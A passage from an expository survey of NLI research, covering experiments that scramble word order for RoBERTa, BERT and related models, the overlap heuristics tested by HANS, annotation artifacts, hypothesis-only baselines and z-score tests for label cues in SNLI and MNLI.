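which falls short of 1 by less than one part in a hundred quadrillion. Its maximum acceptance would be 100%, higher than RoBERTa's. A model that ignored word order completely would do worse than either. It would give every permutation the same answer as the original, so its maximum acceptance would simply equal its ordinary accuracy. The eight points between 90.6% and 98.7% come from pairs on which word order *did* change RoBERTa's answer.

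The other scores are more useful. The table compares RoBERTa on MNLI with the guesser and with an equally accurate model that ignores word order.

| | Maximum acceptance | Random-baseline acceptance | *Pᶜ* | *Pᶠ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on every permutation | 100% | about 48% | 33% | 33% |
| Ignores word order | 90.6% | 90.6% | 100% | no such pairs |
| RoBERTa | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% |

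On pairs it originally got right, RoBERTa kept the right answer for 70.7% of permutations, a little over halfway between random guessing and a model that ignores word order. On pairs it originally got wrong, it did only slightly better than guessing. Together, these figures imply that RoBERTa gave the gold label to about 67% of all scrambled pairs, well below its 90.6% in normal order but still twice the rate expected from guessing.

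Chance also can't explain the models' high confidence. When RoBERTa and related models gave a scrambled MNLI or SNLI pair the gold label, they usually assigned that label most of the probability.

### Older networks, harder data and Chinese

The other models followed the same pattern on MNLI. BART and DistilBERT are pretrained networks similar to BERT, while the last three are older designs.

| Model | Accuracy | Maximum acceptance | Random-baseline acceptance | *Pᶜ* | *Pᶠ* |
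|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 90.6% | 98.7% | 79.4% | 70.7% | 38.3% |
| BART | 90.2% | 98.9% | 78.4% | 68.9% | 39.3% |
| DistilBERT | 80.0% | 96.8% | 77.9% | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| InferSent (recurrent) | 65.8% | 90.4% | 71.2% | 84.2% | 35.9% |
| BiLSTM (recurrent) | 66.2% | 92.5% | 71.1% | 80.0% | 35.1% |
| ConvNet (convolutional) | 63.1% | 92.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% | 34.0% |

The older networks have lower maximum acceptance and higher *Pᶜ*, so they come closer to ignoring word order. InferSent's scores imply that it labelled at least 64% of scrambled pairs correctly, compared with 66% in normal order, so scrambling barely affected its accuracy. The older networks read words in sequence or in small windows, so they could have used word order, but training on MNLI evidently did little to make them use it.

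RoBERTa's results on SNLI were close to those on MNLI, with a *Pᶜ* of 76%. On the first round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose writers looked for pairs that would fool existing models, its accuracy was 45.6% and its *Pᶜ* fell to 39.2%, not far above guessing. Maximum acceptance was still 89.7%, but it is not a kind of accuracy, so the figure does not represent a gain over 45.6%.

A Chinese RoBERTa scored 78.4% on OCNLI, a Chinese NLI dataset, with the words in normal order. Its maximum acceptance was 98.8% and its *Pᶜ* was 72.6%. The results are therefore not specific to English or to the way English models split up words.

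Models accepted a permutation more often when it kept more of the original adjacent word pairs, but the pretrained models still gave the gold label to 66% of the permutations that kept the fewest. Unlike the older networks, the pretrained models also accepted more permutations that put words near their usual kinds of neighbours, such as a noun near an adjective. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the pretrained models may partly reconstruct the original sentence from what they have learned about each word. The evidence is only correlational, but if this explanation is right, these models use some grammatical information even when they label scrambled sentences.

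### Can people do it?

Sinha and colleagues gave 200 scrambled MNLI pairs to two experts in NLI, who labelled 58% and 38% of them correctly. The researchers had chosen only permutations that RoBERTa labelled correctly, so its 100% accuracy can't be fairly compared with the experts' scores.

A fairer comparison uses the half of the pairs that RoBERTa also got right in normal order. On these, the experts scored 65% and 41%, and RoBERTa's average over all permutations of such pairs was 71%. The experts' scores have margins of error of about ten points, so the better expert can't be distinguished from RoBERTa. The comparison still isn't exact, since permutations that RoBERTa gets right may be easier for people too. But it gives little support to the idea that only a machine can label scrambled pairs correctly.

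*BERT & Family Eat Word Salad* (Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar, 2021) reports a second human test. Crowdworkers got 77% of ordinary MNLI pairs right but only 35% of damaged ones, although their instructions were to reconstruct the text as best they could. Shuffling was only one of nine kinds of damage. Two of the others replaced the whole hypothesis with material copied from the premise, so nobody could have recovered the original label. The 35% is therefore a poor measure of how well people cope with shuffled words alone.

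### Two more scrambling studies

Gupta and colleagues changed only one sentence of each pair and measured how often the model's answer stayed the same, whether or not it had been right. When they shuffled the hypothesis so that no two neighbouring words stayed together, the smaller version of RoBERTa gave the same answer as before on 79.4% of MNLI pairs and 81.1% of SNLI pairs. Sorting the words alphabetically had much the same effect. The average probability of the chosen label was about 95% on the shuffled MNLI pairs and 98% on normal ones.

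They also replaced each hypothesis with the words of its premise in alphabetical order, and RoBERTa answered *entailment* on 90.5% of the MNLI pairs. Of the three overlap heuristics, only lexical overlap can produce this result, because an alphabetical list is almost never an unbroken stretch of the premise.

Pham and colleagues tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, another relative of BERT, on two GLUE tasks related to NLI. RTE is a small, older NLI dataset in which the premise is often a paragraph. QNLI asks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. They used only examples that a model had labelled correctly, with equal numbers of the two labels, and shuffled the hypothesis or the question. If *p* is the percentage of answers that stay correct, their word-order sensitivity score is

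(100 − *p*) / (100 − 50).

The sensitivity score is 0 if shuffling changes nothing and 1 if accuracy falls to chance. On average, 75.7% of answers stayed correct on RTE (a sensitivity of 0.49) and 89.4% on QNLI (0.21). The RTE result is less certain because only 144 examples remained for RoBERTa after filtering.

Word matching probably explains much of the QNLI result. Pham and colleagues found 15 attention heads (components that link words to one another) in RoBERTa that connected similar words in the question and the passage regardless of their order. Switching off these 15 of the model's 144 heads cut accuracy on the selected examples from 100% to 75.5%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97%.

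The same pretrained networks could detect scrambling when the labels depended on it. After fine-tuning on CoLA, a GLUE task in which models judge whether a sentence is grammatical, they rejected almost every shuffled sentence. Scrambling therefore had little effect on the answers of models fine-tuned for inference for some reason other than pretraining having left them unable to detect it.

### What is the right answer to a scrambled pair?

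Gupta and colleagues argue that a shuffled hypothesis has no correct label. It states nothing, so it can't follow from the premise, contradict it, or be neutral toward it. In their view, a reliable model should spread its probability evenly over the labels, and a model that confidently keeps its original answer must be relying on the wrong kind of evidence. Sinha and colleagues agree that the task is technically undefined for such input. They say a model sensitive to word order might always answer *neutral* or choose labels at random.

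But if no answer is correct, keeping the old one isn't an error in the ordinary sense. The models had only three labels to choose from, and they weren't trained to express uncertainty about nonsense. Keeping the answer also makes some sense, because a reader who sees "boats", "close", "bars" and "restaurants" in the hypothesis can guess what the sentence said, and a similar guess about the premise leads to *entailment*. People also guess this way to some extent. Pham and colleagues cite a brain-imaging study in which scrambled sentences drew as strong a response as normal ones, as long as words that belong together stayed close to one another.

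An unchanged answer may therefore show that the test item doesn't need word order. Training on scrambled text supports this claim about the dataset more directly. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned models on MNLI with every training sentence permuted, then tested them on normal sentences. RoBERTa scored 87.7%, compared with 90.6% after normal fine-tuning. BART fell from 90.2% to 86.2%, and DistilBERT from 80% to 76%. Scrambling the MNLI training pairs thus lowered scores by only three or four points, though the models had already seen a great deal of normally ordered text in pretraining.

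Swapping the lawyer and the actor in "The lawyer saw the actor" produces a sentence with a definite new meaning, so a model that still answers *entailment* is clearly wrong. A scrambled sentence has no new structure to detect, so scrambling tests alone can't establish syntactic blindness. They do help explain how a model with this weakness could score so well on SNLI and MNLI.

Pham and colleagues also ran an intermediate test, swapping two randomly chosen nouns, which usually leaves a grammatical sentence. When "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" became "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?", RoBERTa still gave a 99% probability that the passage contained the answer. Overall, 85.9% of predictions on RTE and 94.3% on QNLI stayed the same.

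Those percentages aren't error rates, however. Half of the examples were non-entailments, and swapping two nouns in a hypothesis that doesn't follow rarely makes it follow, so a model that keeps its answer is usually right. In the other half, a random swap doesn't always change the correct answer. The subject/object swaps by Nie and colleagues are better evidence, because people checked a sample of them.

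### Pretraining on shuffled text

In all of these experiments, the pretrained networks had learned from normally ordered text before the researchers scrambled any words. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) instead pretrained the smaller version of RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia with the words of each sentence shuffled, then fine-tuned it on normally ordered examples. From the shuffled text, the network could still learn which words tend to occur in the same sentence, but hardly anything about how English arranges them.

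They compared this with several other ways of pretraining. One shuffled the text in chunks of up to four words, keeping the order within each chunk. Another used text made by drawing words at random according to their frequency, so words in the same sentence had no relation to each other. A third used normal text but removed the *position embeddings*, the numbers that encode each word's position. PAWS, in the last column, is a paraphrase task that requires word order, because many of its pairs were made by swapping words.

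| Pretraining | MNLI | RTE | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal text | 86.1% | 73.6% | 94.5% |
| Four-word stretches shuffled | 83.8% | 70.9% | 94.3% |
| Single words shuffled | 82.6% | 68.5% | 89.7% |
| Words drawn by frequency | 71.9% | 53.7% | 58.6% |
| No position embeddings | 63.4% | 54.8% | 57.2% |
| None (random starting values) | 65.7% | 53.0% | 56.6% |

Shuffling lowered accuracy on MNLI by only 3.4 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit of pretraining for such tasks comes from learning which words occur together. They also suggest that models probably need little information about word order and learn most of it during fine-tuning.

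The PAWS column is the most relevant to the source of syntactic blindness. A network pretrained without any normally ordered sentences still reached 89.7% on pairs that differ mainly in word order. It learned from its fine-tuning data, which contained many such pairs. This fits the idea that MNLI-trained models ignore structure because their training pairs seldom require it.

The row without position embeddings is harder to interpret. It doesn't necessarily show that MNLI depends heavily on word order, since the bag-of-words model in McCoy and colleagues' study reached 72% without using it. Both sentences enter RoBERTa as one sequence, so without positions the model can't separate the words of one from those of the other, and that may account for much of the drop.

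### The reply

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, showed that the shuffled text kept some of its order. RoBERTa splits rarer words into pieces, so "unhelpful" might become "un", "help" and "ful". Sinha's group had shuffled whole words before this split, so the pieces of each word stayed together in the right order, and the network could learn from them that neighbouring positions matter. Short sentences also keep some of their original word pairs by chance. Even when Ravishankar and colleagues shuffled the pieces instead of whole words, in smaller models, some information about position survived because certain words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

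The released shuffled model did contain information about normal word order. A simple classifier given the model's internal vectors could identify which of two words came first in a normal sentence 72% of the time. The figure was 80% for the normal model and 50%, or chance, for the model without position embeddings.

They also tested the models on tasks outside GLUE, where shuffled pretraining sometimes cost much more:

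| Task | Normal pretraining | Shuffled pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| CommitmentBank (is the speaker committed to an embedded clause?) | 87.4% | 82.5% |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 77.6% | 72.4% |
| WinoGrande (whom or what does a word refer to?) | 62.9% | 55.7% |

Chance on WinoGrande is 50%, so the shuffled model lost more than half of the normal model's margin over guessing. WinoGrande's items resemble "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him." To work out who "he" is, a reader has to know who did the explaining, and can't tell that from the words alone. Filtering had also removed items that a model could solve from word associations.

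CommitmentBank is the closest of the three to NLI. The model's accuracy on it returned to 87.1% when the shuffle kept stretches of up to four words together, so the model mostly needed local word order there.

Ravishankar and colleagues show that pretraining on shuffled text removes less word-order information than it first seemed to, and that some tasks need more of this information than fine-tuning can supply. Performance on MNLI still drops only slightly, which they consider unsurprising if fine-tuned models solve MNLI by heuristics such as lexical overlap, since those work equally well on shuffled words.

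### Teaching models to reject scrambled input

If models keep their answers on nonsense because nothing in training discourages it, then training them not to should be easy. Sinha and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to be as uncertain as possible on permuted MNLI pairs while still learning the normal ones. Its accuracy on normal pairs stayed at about 91%, and maximum acceptance fell from 98.4% to 32.8%. A model that gave every scrambled pair the same label would also score about a third, since about a third of the pairs have that gold label. Sinha and colleagues see room for further reduction because the score didn't reach zero, but to reach zero, a model would have to avoid the gold label every time, which requires knowing what it is.

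Gupta and colleagues instead added a fourth label, *invalid*, and trained RoBERTa on damaged examples with that label. The model then identified 97.1% of damaged MNLI inputs, and its accuracy on normal pairs fell from 87.3% to 85.4%.

Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2023), in *Towards preserving word order importance through FORCED INVALIDATION*, used a similar method and also tested the trained model on HANS. They trained BERT on equal numbers of normal and scrambled examples, shuffling single words in some of the scrambled examples and stretches of two or three words in others. After this training on MNLI, BERT marked over 99% of pairs as invalid when either sentence was shuffled, and only 1.4% of normal pairs.

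Its HANS scores changed as follows.

| HANS pairs | Ordinary fine-tuning | Forced Invalidation |
|---|---|---|
| Subsequence, entailment | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Subsequence, non-entailment | 0.6% | 38.1% |
| Constituent, entailment | 100% | 99.6% |
| Constituent, non-entailment | 2.7% | 11.5% |

On the lexical overlap pairs, BERT also improved on non-entailments but got worse on entailments.

The rise to 38.1% is striking because the added examples showed only that jumbled text gets a different label, not how a change in structure affects inference. Learning to spot jumbles may have made BERT attend to order more generally. Or BERT may have treated some of the odder HANS premises, such as "Before the actors presented the doctors arrived", as jumbles and so stopped answering *entailment*. A general tendency to reject stilted sentences can't fully explain the rise, since accuracy on the entailed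 subsequence pairs hardly moved. The drop on entailed lexical overlap pairs is more worrying, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues suggest that BERT may have been getting those right by using the shortcut.

The model still misclassified most of the non-entailed subsequence pairs and nearly nine in ten of the non-entailed constituent pairs. Detecting that a sentence is out of order is much easier than working out what a well-ordered one implies. Experiments that add meaningful swaps to the training data, with shuffled examples as a control, test the second ability more directly.

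## What the training corpora teach about overlap and other label cues

Fine-tuning on scrambled MNLI pairs lowers a model's accuracy by only a few points, which suggests that few of those pairs depend on sentence structure. McCoy and colleagues checked this more directly by searching the MNLI training set for pairs that fall under each overlap heuristic and counting how often the heuristic gives the right label.

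| Heuristic | Supporting examples | Contradicting examples | Share supporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Because the heuristics are nested, each row includes the rows below it. Subtracting the second row from the first leaves 1,073 pairs whose hypothesis uses only the premise's words but is not an unbroken stretch of it. Subject/object swaps belong to this group. Of these pairs, 189 (18%) are not entailments, so lexical overlap is least reliable where word order matters most, though it still gives the right label for 82% of them.

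### What ignoring syntax costs in training

A model that got only the 261 contradicting examples wrong would still label more than 99.93% of MNLI's 392,702 training pairs correctly.

Training minimizes the loss, however, and the loss penalizes confident mistakes more than hesitant ones. Suppose a model gives every full-overlap pair the same probabilities, 89% for *entailment* and the other 11% divided between *neutral* and *contradiction* in the proportions that best fit the data. Its average loss on those pairs is at most 0.42, compared with 1.10 for giving the three labels equal probability. The pairs make up only 0.6% of the training set, so perfect predictions on all of them would lower the overall average loss by less than 0.003. (These losses are calculated from the published counts; McCoy and colleagues do not report them.) Training on MNLI therefore puts very little pressure on a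 model to learn how syntax affects inference.

The heuristic's 2,158 supporting examples make up only 0.55% of the training set, so learning a rule for full-overlap pairs alone wouldn't help a model much either. Models seem more likely to learn a looser association between shared words and entailment from the whole corpus, with full overlap as the extreme case.

Even the 261 contradicting examples are weak evidence against the heuristic. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can keep using overlap for everything else and get these right with a second shortcut, answering *contradiction* whenever only the premise has a negation. That leaves 128 pairs, about one in 3,000.

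Only some of the remaining pairs are clean tests of syntax. One does reverse the roles, with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency". Another drops the verb's object, so executives who were free to exercise their stock options become executives who "were free to exercise". A third presents as fact a columnist's claim that liberal education reform has failed, which is the disputed kind of inference from reported speech. McCoy and colleagues think such cases are probably too rare to discourage the heuristics. Later sections cover two ways to strengthen the signal, adding contradicting examples and giving the existing ones more weight.

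The count depends on how one defines overlap. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap in a subset of about 66,000 MNLI training pairs, three times as many as McCoy's group found in the whole set. The difference probably comes from how the two groups matched words, such as how they treated punctuation or repeated words. The higher count is still only 0.2% of the full training set.

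The same subset contains 6,350 non-entailed pairs with an overlap of at least 0.8, so counterexamples are much more common when the hypothesis contains one or two words that are not in the premise. This is consistent with BERT being much more accurate on non-entailed SNLI pairs just below full overlap than on those with full overlap.

### Counts from other datasets

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) report in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* that 8.8% of SNLI's entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, in any order, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. SNLI's labels are almost evenly split, so if these percentages hold for the whole corpus, about 17,000 examples support the lexical overlap heuristic and about 800 contradict it. The heuristic would then apply to 3% of the corpus, five times the share in MNLI, and be right in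 about 96% of those cases.

Overlap also predicts the label when it is far from complete. *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, measures overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words the two sentences share divided by the total number of distinct words across them. The average is 0.41 for entailment, 0.34 for contradiction and 0.30 for neutral. A rule that labels high-overlap pairs as entailment, medium-overlap pairs as contradiction and low-overlap pairs as neutral was right on 57% of the unfiltered pairs. Filtering lowered its accuracy only slightly, to 54%, in the normal version of the dataset, but to 40% in a harder version.

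Some newer datasets use language models to write the pairs. For WANLI, GPT-3 generated examples and crowdworkers then filtered them. Rajaee and colleagues cite tests showing fewer artifacts in WANLI than in MNLI, but that doesn't necessarily mean WANLI has more non-entailed pairs with full overlap.

### Why workers would produce overlap

Min and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers saved effort by reusing the premise when they needed a true sentence. For example, a worker could have deleted words from the SNLI premise "A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill" to write its entailed hypothesis, "A little kid in blue sledding".

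Workers trying to save effort would also rarely write a non-entailed hypothesis using only the premise's words. The easiest way to write a false sentence is to add "not" or replace an activity with an incompatible one, and either change usually introduces a word that the premise lacks. A neutral hypothesis needs information that the premise doesn't give, which also usually requires new words. Swapping the subject and object would keep overlap complete, but the worker would have to think of doing so and would need a premise in which both nouns could plausibly play either role.

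When the premise already contains a negation, however, the easiest way to contradict it is to delete the negation. This produces a non-entailed pair with full overlap, and it may explain why such pairs make up half of MNLI's contradicting examples.

The corpus counts are well established, but this account of how workers behaved is conjecture. Min and colleagues say only that workers "may have overused" overlap, and Gururangan and colleagues are similarly cautious in inferring from sentence lengths that workers removed words. McCoy and colleagues go further, conjecturing that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would make the heuristics attractive. They reason that MNLI covers many genres, so the shortage of contradicting examples is unlikely to come from any one genre. All three groups studied the finished sentences and did not observe people writing them.

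Laziness is probably only one of the causes. Careful writers would also produce many entailments with high overlap, because removing a detail from a plain affirmative sentence normally leaves it true.

### Predicting the label without the premise

Other cues in these datasets don't involve the premise. In 2018, two groups trained classifiers that received only the hypothesis. If the label depended only on how the two sentences relate, these classifiers should do no better than always choosing the most common label.

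Gururangan and colleagues used a simple classifier based on words and pairs of adjacent words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) used a version of the recurrent network InferSent. Both models did much better than that baseline.

| Dataset | Most common label | Word-based classifier | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
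| MNLI, genres seen in training | 35% | 53.9% | 55.5% |
| MNLI, new genres | 35% | 52.3% | 55.2% |

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* between each word and each label,

log [ *p*(word, label) / (*p*(word) *p*(label)) ].

This measure is zero if the word and the label occur together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. The researchers added 100 to each raw count so that very rare words wouldn't top the list.

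Entailed hypotheses tended to contain general words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which often replace something more specific in the premise. Neutral hypotheses tended to add details, using words such as "tall", "favorite" and "because". Contradictions tended to contain "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing". "Sleeping" also predicted contradiction, because a sleeping person can't be doing whatever the photograph shows. "Cat" did too, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs.

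Some of these habits may come from the instructions. SNLI's workers saw example hypotheses about dogs in a field that included "animals", "outdoors" and "to catch a stick". Gururangan and colleagues suspect that these examples primed workers to use general nouns, mention outdoor settings and add purposes.

Poliak and colleagues measured the share of a word's occurrences that carried a given label. In SNLI, all 52 occurrences of "Nobody" were in contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping". Of the 44 occurrences of "tall", 93% were in neutral hypotheses. But even the most revealing words are fairly rare, so a classifier needs many of them to reach 67% accuracy.

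Hypothesis length is another cue. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine tokens, while 60% of entailed hypotheses have seven or fewer. About half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailed. Length is less informative in MNLI, possibly because its genres vary more.

Models newer than those of 2018 still pick up such cues. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) reports that the leading contradiction cues in a hypothesis-only model are "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The model's average confidence is 0.84 for contradiction, compared with 0.62 for neutral and 0.58 for entailment. The link between negation and contradiction seems to come from how people wrote the data. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reports that the link is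 absent from text produced under more natural conditions.

### Are workers always to blame?

Poliak and colleagues tested ten datasets and grouped them by how researchers had made them. For two, SNLI and MNLI, workers wrote the hypotheses. For five, people labelled pairs that researchers had mostly assembled or edited automatically. The other three consisted of examples converted from other language tasks.

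Their hypothesis-only model beat the most common label on six of the ten datasets. It gained the most on SNLI (35 points), 20 points on MNLI, and nothing on four others. This fits the idea that free writing leaves cues, but the model also gained 21 points on SPR, one of the converted datasets. SPR covers properties such as whether a participant in an event was conscious. The model could predict without the premise that experts are "sentient" and a campaign isn't, which reflects knowledge about the world rather than an accident of annotation.

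In FN+, another converted dataset, the cue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical. The dataset's builders had created hypotheses by automatically replacing words in the premise, which produced sentences like "That is the road the system works". Poliak and colleagues checked 50 non-entailed and 50 entailed hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly, and found that 20% of the non-entailed ones were grammatical, compared with 88% of the entailed ones.

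*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on three datasets written by large language models, so these datasets contain label cues too. Classifiers trained on one of these datasets did much better on the others than on SNLI, which might mean that the language models share patterns that differ from those of human writers. The explanation that human writers take shortcuts to finish a tedious job quickly doesn't apply directly to language models. The language models may have learned these patterns from human text, or writing one hypothesis per label may lead any writer to similar solutions.

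### How the cues differ from overlap

Most of these cues are visible in the hypothesis alone, but overlap is a relation between two sentences.

| Cue | Label it suggests | Sentences needed | Example from the corpora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full word overlap | Entailment | Both | 89% of 2,419 MNLI pairs |
| Negation only in the premise | Contradiction | Both | "I don't care" / "I care" |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | Hypothesis | "Nobody": all 52 occurrences in SNLI |
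| General words | Entailment | Hypothesis | "Instrument": 90% of 20 occurrences |
| Added detail | Neutral | Hypothesis | "Tall": 93% of 44 occurrences |
| Length | Entailment if short, neutral if long | Hypothesis | Half of SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral |

All of them may reflect workers' economy of effort. Deleting words from the premise makes a hypothesis shorter and keeps overlap high, so the two cues often agree. Replacing "dogs" with "animals" also produces an entailment, but it lowers overlap, so in that case the cues disagree. Adding "not" creates a negation cue and removes full overlap at the same time. A full-overlap hypothesis can contain a negation only if the premise contains one too. (Sentence structure can also become a shortcut if one structure mostly goes with one label, as a later section on large language models describes.)

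Removing every hypothesis-only cue from a dataset need not weaken the overlap cue. An invented dataset of four pairs shows why.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The old dog slept. | The dog slept. | Entailment |
| The cat ate. | The dog slept. | Neutral |
| The old cat ate. | The cat ate. | Entailment |
| The dog slept. | The cat ate. | Neutral |

Each hypothesis appears once with each label, so the dataset has no hypothesis-only cues, and a classifier that sees only the hypothesis can't do better than 50%. But the overlap heuristic, which answers *entailment* when every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, labels all four pairs correctly.

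*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) found the same separation in practice. Its method trains a deliberately biased model, then trains the main model on what the biased one leaves unexplained. The main model improved more on HANS when the biased model was designed to capture word overlap than when the biased model was given only hypotheses. The paper attributes this to a hypothesis-only model's inability to capture overlap.

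Neither cue helps on DPR, one of the converted datasets that Poliak and colleagues tested. Each hypothesis replaces a pronoun in the premise with one of the two things it might refer to. "People raise dogs because they are obedient" entails "People raise dogs because dogs are obedient", but not "People raise dogs because people are obedient". Both hypotheses use only words from the premise. Chance is about 50% on DPR, where the hypothesis-only model scored 49.95% and the best published system at the time scored 49.5%. DPR has only about 3,400 pairs, so a shortage of training data may also have held back the published system.

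Filtering can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if contradictions containing "no" are removed because they are too easy, most of the remaining examples with "no" will be neutral or entailed, which makes the word a cue against contradiction. Filtering also removes good examples, such as those that teach a model that dogs are animals.

### A test for label cues

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a general standard for detecting such cues. The paper calls a task a *competency problem* if no single feature by itself carries any information about the label. In a three-label NLI dataset that met this standard, "not" would appear equally often with each label, and a model could predict the label only from how the words combine.

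To explain why real datasets fall short, they imagine a writer who draws examples from an unbiased supply. Whenever a certain feature appears with the label the writer disfavours, the writer discards the example with probability *r* and draws again. With two labels, the feature then appears with the favoured label with probability

1 / (2 − *r*).

This probability is 1/2 if the writer discards nothing, 2/3 if *r* is 1/2, and 1 if the writer discards every such example. Collecting more data in the same way leaves it unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. More annotators help if their habits differ and cancel out, but not if they all picked up the same habit from the instructions. Gardner and colleagues offer this as a model of the resulting data, not of how people write.

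To test for a cue, they take the *n* examples that contain a feature, calculate the share *p* that have a given label, and compare it with *p*₀, the share expected if the feature carried no information:

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n*).

The denominator is the amount by which *p* would typically vary by chance, so *z* measures how many such steps separate *p* from *p*₀.

Gardner and colleagues applied the test to individual words in SNLI, with *p*₀ = 1/3, and found many more cues than earlier studies had. Some were ordinary words. "For" and "to" had the highest scores for neutral, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

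The test works equally well for overlap. McCoy's counts give *n* = 2,419 and *p* = 2,158/2,419, or about 0.89. With *p*₀ = 1/3, the denominator is about 0.0096, and

*z* ≈ (0.892 − 0.333) / 0.0096 ≈ 58.

Neither paper reports this figure, which comes from putting the counts from one into the formula from the other. Gardner and colleagues used a strict threshold, equivalent to a *z* of about 5, to account for testing 28,000 words at once. Chance therefore can't explain the link between full overlap and entailment in MNLI.

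If full overlap carried no information about the label, the 2,158 entailed pairs with full overlap would come with about 4,316 non-entailed ones. MNLI has 261, as if the imaginary writer had discarded 94% of those non-entailed pairs.

*z* grows with the square root of *n*, so a high *z* does not mean that a cue is useful. A word that occurs 100,000 times and appears in entailment pairs 35% of the time has a *z* of about 11, but knowing the word is present hardly improves a guess at the label. Full overlap has both a high *z* and a high *p*, but it applies to few pairs.

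### Is every correlation spurious?

Gardner and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, all simple correlations between features and labels are spurious. In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that this treats very different correlations alike. Suppose reviewers tend to like pizza, so that both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. In "the pizza was amazing", "pizza" is irrelevant to the label because changing it to "movie" leaves the sentiment positive, whereas changing "amazing" to "greasy" reverses it.

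He also shows how hard it is to meet their standard. In his example, a writer can express approval with "is delicious" or "isn't disappointing", and disapproval with "is disappointing" or "isn't delicious". Writers would have to choose the negated form exactly half the time, in both praise and criticism, for neither the verb nor the adjective to predict the sentiment. People don't write that way, and this isn't an annotation artifact in any useful sense. Eisenstein concludes that a correlation alone can't show that a cue is spurious, and that one also needs to know something about the task.

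Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, apply a similar idea to overlap. They define two quantities for a feature *x* and a label *y*:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example with both *x* and *y* would lose the label if one changed the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if one added the feature.

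"The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Changing "actor" to "teacher", "paid" to "liked", or "doctor" to "guard" in the hypothesis removes the entailment. Changing "the actor" to "an actor" preserves it, but most random replacements would not. Overlap therefore has a high probability of necessity for entailment. Its probability of sufficiency is lower, because a hypothesis with the nouns swapped, such as "The doctor paid the actor", overlaps fully with the premise but is not entailed by it.

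This is a good reason not to aim for a *z* of zero. People also notice whether a hypothesis introduces somebody new, and a model that ignored this would be worse at NLI. The mistake is not checking who did what as well. Some association between overlap and entailment would exist even in carefully written data, so 1/3 is too low a baseline for judging how much of the 89% is an artifact. MNLI has too few full-overlap pairs in which the answer depends on who did what.

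### What counts can't show

Corpus counts can identify shortcuts a model could learn, but experiments on trained models are needed to show which ones it did learn. Gururangan and colleagues divided test pairs into "easy" ones, which their hypothesis-only classifier got right, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. Three models given both sentences scored 92–93% on SNLI's easy pairs and 69–73% on its hard ones. The researchers conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts. The gap is consistent with that conclusion, but the hard pairs may be more difficult in other ways, and the models still got more than twice as many of them right as they would have by guessing.

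Gardner and colleagues have more direct evidence for individual words. They gave a model fine-tuned on SNLI a single word as one sentence of the pair and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared 50 words with high *z* scores and 50 with low ones. The label's average probability was higher for the high-scoring words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. The model had therefore learned to associate these words with their labels, though it may weigh them differently in a full sentence.

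The findings on overlap depend on the test. Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise.

| Model | Non-entailed HANS pairs right | Non-entailed high-overlap MNLI pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa (larger version) | 56.2% | 93.6% |

They argue that HANS also tests knowledge that MNLI rarely requires, such as how to interpret passives, so its scores exaggerate the models' reliance on overlap. That is a fair warning about the size of the problem, but many of the MNLI pairs have less than full overlap, so a word found only in the hypothesis could reveal the answer, as in the SNLI pair about the wheelchairs.

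An experiment by Rajaee and colleagues suggests that the ratio of supporting to contradicting examples can't be the whole explanation. They turned NLI into a fill-in-the-blank task, so BERT could answer "yes", "maybe" or "no" before any NLI training. At that stage it correctly labelled 57.5% of HANS's entailed pairs and 53.1% of its non-entailed pairs. After fine-tuning on a few dozen MNLI examples, the figures were 98.3% and 3.3%.

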